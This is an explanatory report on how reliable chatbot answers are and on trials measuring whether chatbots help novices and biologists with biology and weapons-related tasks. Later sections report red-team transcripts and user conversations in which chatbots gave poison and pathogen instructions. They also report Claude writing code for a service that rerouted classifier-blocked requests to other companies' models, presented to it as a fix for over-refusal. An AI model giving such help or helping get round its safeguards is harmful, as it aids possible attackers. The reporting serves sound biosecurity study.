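In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The question writers had good reason to get their answers right. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, and there was $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. Each question needed a worked solution, and reviewers with graduate degrees examined the submissions.

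FutureHouse used an AI system as well as human reviewers. An answer that contradicts a published paper may also be right, since the paper may be wrong. But the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to fully verify the answer. Checking a hard answer properly can take longer than writing the question.

The makers' selection method also let errors accumulate. They rejected any question that leading models answered correctly, but when the answer key was wrong, a model that gave the true answer appeared to have failed, so the question stayed in. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

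After the exam's release, its makers invited the public to report errors and corrected some questions. They also organised their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, well below FutureHouse's figure.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit of the whole exam, confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. A correction could concern only the wording or the worked solution, so the number of wrong answers is smaller than the number of corrections. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong.

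Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they used models to help find errors and suggest corrections. This could have shifted the new key towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. They also found that when a model confidently disagreed with the key, the key was often wrong. A specialist who sees a chatbot contradict a reference book therefore can't assume that the book is right. Some answers, such as those to the 689 unsettled questions, remain in doubt even after several experts have worked on them.

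### Checks that work, and their limits

A reader can often catch a made-up detail by tracing it to its source. A search of a library catalogue would have exposed all three false dissertation titles in a minute. The reader also needs to open the source and find the passage, because current models rarely invent a reference but sometimes misreport what a real one found, as Anthropic's biology reviewers noticed with Mythos 5.1. Even when a citation is accurate, the reader must still decide whether the source is reliable and applies to their case. For example, someone who had looked up whether bromide can replace chloride would have found sources saying it can.

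Asking again works best in a new conversation that doesn't contain the first answer. Challenging a chatbot in the same conversation is less reliable, because it may abandon a correct answer or stick to a wrong one. The three different birthdays showed that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing. Matching answers are stronger evidence against guessing when there are more possible answers. Two random guesses at a birthday will match only about once in 365 times, while two at a yes-or-no question will match half the time.

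Repeated answers can also agree because the model makes the same mistake each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three every time, although the right answer is one. A different company's chatbot is a somewhat better second opinion, but it was probably trained on many of the same texts and may repeat their errors. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also miscounted the Ds.

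The letter count is easy to check directly, and many harder claims have a consequence that is almost as easy to test. For example, a chatbot might falsely state that collisions conserve velocity. If a 1.5-kilogram cart rolling at 2 metres per second hits a stationary 0.5-kilogram cart and sticks to it, that statement implies that the first cart keeps moving at 2 metres per second while the second stays at rest, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. Conservation of momentum gives both carts a speed of 1.5 metres per second, which anyone with two toy carts and a phone camera could roughly confirm.

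This kind of check doesn't depend on trusting another text, but it requires enough knowledge to work out what should follow from the answer. A wrong answer can also pass a weak test. For example, a chemist who ignored the positions of the NMR signals could mistake methyl propanoate for ethyl acetate. Some tests take too long, such as waiting for next year's election to check a forecast, and many judgements about foreign policy imply nothing measurable. Other tests are too dangerous to try. The man who replaced his salt with bromide thought of his diet as a personal experiment, and he ended up in hospital.

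## Do the answers help people do what they could not do before?

Chatbot answers help people do written tasks they could not do before. With the chatbots of 2025, novices answered hard biology questions correctly more than three times as often as with the internet alone. Trained biologists also write better plans with a chatbot, though judges did not consider even the best plans fully viable. In the laboratory, 2025-generation chatbots made no clear difference to how many novices completed a demanding set of tasks. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists.

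### How an uplift trial works

To test whether a chatbot helps beginners bake sourdough bread, a researcher could recruit 100 people who have never baked and randomly assign each to one of two groups. Both groups would have the same kitchen, ingredients, time and internet access, but only one could also use a chatbot. If people chose their own group, those who picked the chatbot might be more patient or more at ease with technology, and might have baked better bread anyway. Random assignment tends to even out such differences.

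The control group, which has only the internet, shows how many beginners would have succeeded without the chatbot. Judges score the loaves without knowing who baked them, because a judge who expects the chatbot to help may be more generous to its users. The researcher also registers the definition of success before the trial starts, to avoid choosing the most flattering measure afterwards.

Even if the chatbot is useless, one group will usually do a little better by luck. Researchers therefore calculate a P value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the chatbot as the one they got. By convention, they call a result significant if P is below 0.05. They also give an interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A non-significant result can mean that the chatbot doesn't help or that the trial was too small to detect the help.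 Any effect is probably small if the interval is narrow and close to zero, but a wide interval leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

The researcher must also choose between written and laboratory tasks. In a written trial, people answer questions or draft a plan, and experts mark the result. This is fairly quick and can cover subjects that would be unsafe to test in practice, but a plan that experts rate highly may still fail. A laboratory trial shows whether people can do the work, but it has to use harmless material and takes much longer. The largest so far cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of the trial's authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

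### The first trials, on paper

RAND and OpenAI both published written trials in 2024. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot from the summer of 2023 and some without one. Experts found no significant difference in viability between the plans made with a chatbot and those made without (P = 0.64). The teams used the public versions of the models and had trouble with refusals, which may have hidden some of the models' ability.

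OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. These gains were not statistically significant, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes them as at most a mild uplift. The results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old.

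### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues at the research nonprofit Active Site. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. None of them had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they were new to the laboratory but often not to biology.

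A computer assigned 77 participants to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots were the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with their safety classifiers (separate filters that flag risky requests) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before being assigned to a group. The team blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines for the control group.

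The tasks represented the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team separated them and used low-risk materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless gene-therapy virus. The other two were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

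Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the staff who tested them did not know which group each came from. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but did so before the analysts learned who had used a chatbot.

The table combines success rates from the paper and from Active Site's own summary with the P values in the paper.

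| Task | With chatbots | Internet alone | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, because someone who failed at any of them could not build a virus. Four people with chatbots and five without succeeded at all three. None of the differences in the table is significant.

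Cell culture comes closest to a significant improvement, and some accounts of the trial say it reached one. That is correct only for the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of those with chatbots succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). This comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves people out after the random assignment. The P values also come from one-sided tests, which look only for an effect in the chatbots' favour. Testing for an effect in either direction would roughly double them. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing four separate tasks after the warm-up. If four independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%.

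Still, chatbots probably did help with cell culture. People who had them succeeded about six days sooner on average, and the typical successful participant needed three attempts with a chatbot, compared with four without one.

Chatbot users also got further in the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the chatbot group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few people who are good at one task can raise the completion rates for all its steps.

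After seeing how few people had finished, the team also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in people's skill. They estimated that someone with a chatbot is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind as someone without one. The interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots make success less likely, to 2.62. The estimated probability that chatbots help at all is about 86%.

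### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so luck had a large influence on the main result. If one more chatbot user had succeeded, the groups would have tied at five each. With two more, the chatbot group would have been ahead.

The interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to 6.9 points in favour of the chatbots, so a very large uplift is unlikely. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected chatbots to raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, an increase of 21.6 points. Even half that increase falls outside the interval.

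The results are still compatible with a smaller but important effect. If chatbots doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the increase would be 6.6 points, just inside the interval. The team calculated that a trial with so few successes would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. The trial therefore can't show that chatbots were useless to novices in mid-2025.

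The result still surprised many specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with chatbots. The superforecasters gave 8% and 16%, while the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. They expected novices to do well with or without chatbots, so they may have forgotten how hard their own methods are to learn.

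The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### How the novices used the chatbots

The trial records suggest some reasons why the chatbots did not help more. The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often made mistakes with joining DNA, which required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials. Chatbot users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were no quicker to submit correct ones.

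Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Video can convey tacit knowledge, such as how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, better than text can. Chatbot users came to consider the chatbots less helpful than they had in the second week of the trial, while the control group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

Some participants may have used the chatbots poorly. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what went wrong. But people who used the chatbots more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Heavy users may have been the ones who were stuck, so better use might still have helped.

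### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory study had a more encouraging result for the chatbot. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five people had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. According to Los Alamos, OpenAI provided the models and the laboratory paid for the study from its own research funds.

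Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. Those who failed could try again, and after two attempts four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives three of five for the control group, but its own account of the two attempts adds up to only two successes.

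The numbers are too small to measure uplift, as Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge. A specialist also helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could do alone. The pilot's laboratory observations are more useful. While preparing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. It kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, and people found it distracting. The text answers from o1 avoided this problem but were often so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

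The results of the two trials are compatible. In the Los Alamos pilot, the task took days instead of weeks, and the researchers supplied everything needed. The most promising result in the trial by Hong and colleagues was also in cell culture, where people mainly needed clear instructions for a well-known procedure.

### Written tests show a much larger effect

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory. Some were difficult exam questions, and others required programming. Participants could use several leading models from the first half of 2025 and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

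Novices with chatbots were right about three and a half times as often as novices with the internet alone, but they still got most of the questions wrong. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is a ratio of odds. Novices with the internet alone got about 5% of the answers right, so their odds of a right answer were 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or a success rate of about 18%.

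On the Virology Capabilities Test, chatbots raised novices' scores from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the 22.2% that virologists scored without chatbots. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31% for experts. On a molecular biology test, however, experts scored 32.5% and novices with chatbots only 25.3%. The novices with chatbots beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts took. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this comparison probably understates their ability somewhat.

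The chatbots often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the people who could consult it. The Oxford medical trial had a similar result. Most of the novices in the biology study tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. These novices may sometimes have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

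The results on Humanity's Last Exam are poor evidence that a novice and a chatbot can do better together than the chatbot alone. Novices scored 27.8% with chatbots, while the best model alone scored 21.1%, but some of the novices had found exam questions posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped using the exam early for this reason.

Chatbots did not improve novices' scores on one long virology task, where they scored 53.4% with chatbots and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the research paper that the task was based on, which suggests that much of the benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information. This result should be treated with some caution because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

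The written study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the exam-style questions, too few to represent novices in general, and some had experience in testing language models. They alternated between working with and without chatbots, which cancels out differences in ability. The programming tasks had 47 other participants, who used either chatbots or the internet alone. Despite these weaknesses, the difference is far too large to attribute to luck.

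When they were completely certain of an answer, novices in the study were right about 45% of the time with chatbots and about 35% without them. The chatbots improved their calibration, but certainty was still a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Nearly 90% of the chatbot users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Some may have met a refusal and not mentioned it, so this figure does not measure how often the models refused.

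### Amazon's trial across four kinds of weapon

Nearly all uplift trials concern biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a trial by Amazon that collected written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 people with limited training. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the unreleased model that Amazon was testing.

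Some participants wrote a plan with the model, and others with ordinary internet search. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Amazon counted an improvement as uplift only if it was significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Having both comparisons is useful because no group revised its plans without the model, so the revised plans could have improved through the extra day's work alone.

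Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Even a clear improvement of eight points on a 100-point scale would not have counted, so the trial does not rule out smaller effects in the other fields. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the limit on a second test.

The chemistry result shows that a model can give good answers without providing uplift. Experts judged that 69% of the chemistry plans reflected expert-level instruction from the model, compared with 19% in biology, yet the chemistry plans did not meet the standard for uplift. Participants may have found equally useful material online, or they may not have known how to use the model's advice. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a baseline ability in models and does not distinguish dangerous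 models from harmless ones.

### Trials with trained biologists

Trained people may get more from a chatbot because they can ask better questions and spot more of its mistakes. The published evidence all concerns written work, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which tests its models before releasing them.

Anthropic's early trials were small and included people without specialist training. In one from early 2025, chatbot users wrote better attack plans than the control group, but even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a virology trial with PhD-level biologists. Those who had the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.

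A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the underlying scores, because it could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 89%. The 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview are easier to interpret. In a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with chatbots averaged 64% of the available marks and those without averaged 37%, a significant difference. The judges did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

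The ratio between these two scores is about 1.7, lower than for Opus 4.5, but the newer model did not necessarily help less. Nobody can score more than 1, so the ratio can be at most 2.7 when the control group scores 0.37. Tasks and judges can also differ between trials. Biologists with a chatbot wrote much better plans than similar biologists without one, but their plans still had faults that mattered.

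Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.6 in two uplift trials, one on virology and one on what it calls creative biology. When it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic considered that model's uplift limited for people who could not otherwise make a weapon, but was uncertain how much it might speed up the work of those who already have expertise. The graders' time estimates for Mythos 5.2 are less reliable than a comparison with a control group, because the graders had to imagine the work the teams would have done without the model.

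A company that tests its own models chooses the tasks, recruits the participants and decides which figures to publish. Still, the trials with Anthropic's models are the best public evidence on trained people, and their results are consistent with OpenAI's 2024 study, in which biologists with doctorates gained more than students. Esvelt's small trial suggests that such gains may not extend to unfamiliar subjects.

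### Why nobody has tested trained people in the laboratory

Laboratory trials have so far recruited novices, partly because novices are easier to compare. People who have never grown cells start from much the same point, whereas two virologists may differ by 15 years of experience, and one may have used the test's method before. If each group has only ten people, a single veteran can change the result more than the chatbot does.

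A trial could reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with a chatbot and another without. But the tasks would have to be equally hard, and the experts would learn from the first task. METR adds that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and that research with possible harmful uses needs stricter supervision.

Other laboratory work gives only indirect evidence. In December 2025 OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 suggest improvements to a routine method for copying DNA. Scientists tried the suggestions and gave the model the results, and it then proposed further changes, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025). OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the method became 79 times as efficient. This shows that a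 model can give trained people useful ideas, but it doesn't measure uplift, because no similar team tried to improve the method without the model.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

The written study by Zhang and colleagues and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used many of the same models, so differences between models can't explain the gap. A lack of scientific training can't explain it either, because most of the people in the laboratory studied science, while the ten who took the written exams came from fields such as English and philosophy.

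One reason for the gap is that a chatbot can do a written task by itself. A novice can copy its answer into the form and, if the answer is right, get full marks without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbot users' answers often seemed to contain the models' own text, and that users who deferred to the models tended to score better. In the laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice by hand, notice when the result looks wrong and describe it well enough to get further help.

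The questions also differ, because a novice in the laboratory has to discover what to ask. If their cell cultures are dying because the equipment is dirty, they may blame the temperature and ask a clear question about that. The chatbot may then give a correct answer that doesn't help.

Finally, success at a long process depends on the hardest part. In the laboratory trial, 16% of the chatbot users joined the DNA correctly, so no more than 16% could have completed all three core tasks, even if chatbots had helped everyone succeed at cell culture. A written test with separate questions has no such limit, because every additional right answer raises the score.

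For these reasons, a large uplift on written tasks does not imply a large uplift in practice. Written results still matter, because choosing materials and planning the work are real obstacles, and a person with good laboratory skills may need help only with those. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, points out that a novice could also design an experiment with a chatbot and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The novice would then avoid most of the manual obstacles. No trial has tested this arrangement from design to result.

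### How far do the 2025 results apply to current chatbots?

Both large studies of novices used models from mid-2025, and the laboratory participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial. Scores on written tests have risen a great deal since then. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading models now score well above o3, one of the models used in both studies.

The improvement may matter most where the laboratory participants had the most trouble with the chatbots. In 2025, models often chose the wrong sequences and materials for joining DNA. SecureBio has since found that leading models match or beat PhD biologists on well-documented computer tasks of this kind. If a current chatbot reliably gave novices the right list of materials, more of them would start with a workable plan. They would still have to do the work by hand, and it is unknown how many would finish.

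Automation could reduce the manual work too. In the November study *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory robot and its instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments, operated the laboratory bench and judged the results. The study did not compare people with and without a chatbot, so it provides little evidence of what a novice could do with the same equipment.

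People who have used chatbots every day for another year may also ask better questions than the participants did after four hours of training. On the other hand, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with the safety classifiers switched off. Someone at home would have to find the equipment and materials, and would face those safeguards. A chatbot might help them find equipment, but the trial did not test this.

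METR proposes repeating large laboratory trials about every six months and using them to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything useful. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who, after learning the 2025 results, expected only 7% of chatbot users to complete all three core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because most of the forecasters lowered them after seeing that they had greatly overestimated the 2025 chatbots, and because models' scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expect.

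## What have people asked for, and what were they told?

People have asked chatbots how to make poisons, alter dangerous viruses and track warships. The chatbots refused some requests and answered others in detail. Most of what the public knows comes from two newspaper investigations and the companies' own reports on misuse. These sources withhold the most dangerous details, so readers have to rely on the judgement of the people who saw the conversations.

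### Transcripts from scientists who test chatbots

In April 2026 the New York Times published an investigation, reprinted in The Star, based on more than a dozen chatbot conversations. Experts who look for dangerous answers, some at the request of AI companies, had shared them with the newspaper. The conversations covered several stages of a biological attack, from obtaining material to avoiding detection.

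Esvelt, the MIT geneticist, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but withheld others that he considered too dangerous. A scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic. It produced 8,000 words of instructions, which the scientist said contained mistakes but could still have helped someone with bad intentions.

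David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, described a conversation with a chatbot that a company had hired him to test before release. He said that it explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and planned an attack using the pathogen, answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask". A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the chatbot, and he asked the newspaper reporting his account not to name the pathogen. The company added safeguards after the test, but he thought they were insufficient. Because the test took place before release, it doesn't show what the public could get from the finished product.

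The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Palacios doubted that an amateur could build a virus and was also more concerned about experienced people.

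Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had found that Esvelt's Gemini conversations were harmless and that the information in them was public. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the virus, which suggests that it saw some reason for caution.

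The experts and the companies may both be right, because an incomplete plan can be useless to a novice and still save a specialist some time. Outsiders can't judge this without the details that the newspaper withheld. The experts also chose which conversations to share, and the investigation gives no count of the requests that chatbots refused. It therefore shows that chatbots could give such answers, but not how often an ordinary user would have got one. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.

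The transcripts show that a refusal was sometimes followed by an answer. In one, ChatGPT declined to do a calculation because someone could easily misuse the result, then did it for a harmless material. When the reporters asked Claude about a crop disease, it refused and suggested an older model, which answered in detail. Anthropic said it offers older models on purpose because they are less likely to give harmful information.

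### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and pathogens

The Wall Street Journal's investigation was about people who appear to have been ordinary users. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates the investigation to 25 July 2026. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) says the Journal's sources included biological weapons researchers and current and former employees of the major AI companies. These sources said hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons after OpenAI improved it in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

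Some users received patiently explained instructions that OpenAI employees thought someone with high-school biology could follow. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees kept finding problematic answers after the release of GPT-5, whose risk rating OpenAI reportedly lowered that autumn.

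Hundreds of people asked a chatbot dangerous questions, but not all of them received equally detailed answers, according to a Korean newspaper report, 이 (2026), *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*. The exact number of detailed answers is not public. One user reportedly spoke of using a poison on a family member. Nobody has established whether the users were preparing a crime or testing how the chatbot would respond.

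The specialists' verdict is serious, but the public knows of it only through unnamed people, who described what unnamed specialists thought of conversations that remain private. It is also unclear how the specialists tested the answers. They may have compared them with published methods or simply judged whether they looked right, which would be much weaker evidence. OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

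### The dispute over telling the police

OpenAI suspended the users' accounts but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such questions to the police when it considers them a credible real-world danger. According to CybersecAsia, no US federal law requires companies to report such questions. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days, but a user's suspicious question may not count as either.

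OpenAI's staff have disagreed about when to report violent users to the police. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of an earlier Journal article, says the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. Some employees wanted to alert the police more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

Few people who ask about poisons are likely to be planning to poison someone, which makes it hard to decide whom to report. Suppose 400 people ask and four of them mean harm. If the company reports everyone, it gives the police the names of 396 novelists, students, worried parents and others who have done nothing wrong. If it reports only the ten who mention a victim, it may catch one or two of the four and miss those who worded their questions carefully. The user who mentioned a family member seems the strongest case for a report,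 though even that remark could have been a test.

Suspending an account avoids these false accusations, but the user keeps the answer and can open an account with another company, which may know nothing about the first conversation.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes misuse that the company found on its own service and stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from fraud to missile development. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support a weapons programme. Anthropic believes that no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform.

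| Subject of the research | Help requested | What the safeguards stopped | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Writing a grant application | The requests about the application | Later editing of research documents |
| Bird flu | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Use of the stronger models for this work | Weeks of help from two weaker models |
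| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Writing a grant application | Nothing | The whole application |
| Animal venoms | Cataloguing and designing molecules | Very little | Most of the work |
| Toxins | Redesigning molecules and writing progress reports | Very little | Most of the work |

The chikungunya application proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked the requests. Anthropic investigated further because the work was planned for a military research institute, although the application described civilian researchers. The company found that the requests had come through an unauthorised service whose users included dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

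Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The service began sending sensitive questions to other companies' models, which were more likely to answer them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit documents about the chikungunya research. These documents now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, and Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

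The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project was about how the virus adapts to mammals, knowledge that can help people recognise a natural threat early or create one. All the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says its classifiers prevented the researcher from using stronger models for this work, and estimates that the researcher gained little beyond clerical help.

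That estimate may be somewhat low. Anthropic says Claude also helped to design the study, interpret results and decide which experiments to do first, which laboratories don't usually leave to clerical staff. Weak models may do this work badly, as Anthropic argues, but its estimate does not come from an uplift trial. The project was also at a very early stage, so there were few results to judge the advice by.

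In the third case, a customer of another unauthorised service used Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it escape the immune system, and the classifier allowed the request for that reason. But the same information could help someone who wants a virus to evade immunity, because it identifies a gene they would need to keep.

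The last two projects involved molecules that cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a program that designs new ones. Painkillers were among the goals, but some of the same starting points could lead to paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic built its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the classifier mostly did not interfere when specialists worked on new compounds.

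The cases show two kinds of failure. In the chikungunya case, the filter detected the request, and the user went elsewhere. In the venom and toxin cases, the filter worked as Anthropic intended but did not cover the activity. A stricter filter would reduce the second kind of failure but would also block people who really are looking for painkillers.

Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but in three of the five cases Claude had already done most or all of the work the user wanted. Some news coverage obscured this by using "blocked" in the headline, as in Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* and McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

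### Why Anthropic does not claim harmful intent

Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and says it is not claiming that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them. It also withheld some details of the agents and techniques.

The main reason for caution is dual use. The same research can serve peaceful or harmful purposes, and even the scientists doing it may not know which. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Only an inner circle knew its purpose, so most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

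Anthropic treats the users' secrecy as a warning sign, and it may be one. But Anthropic does not offer its service in the places where they were, so anyone there had to hide their location to use Claude, whatever they were studying. Secrecy beyond what was needed to get access would be stronger evidence. The vague progress reports are an example, although a scientist might also be vague to protect an unpublished discovery from competitors.

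Volz reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Two outside specialists who reviewed the report before publication were less cautious. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI.

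Weber's description goes beyond the published evidence. The report links some of the work to states and one project to a military institute, but it does not show that any user was developing a weapon. Volz says that Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but not whether they saw the conversations it is based on.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. McPhillips describes all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable potential for misuse. The difference matters because describing them all as concerning would suggest that scientists in these countries use Claude mainly for dangerous work.

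### When harmless answers add up

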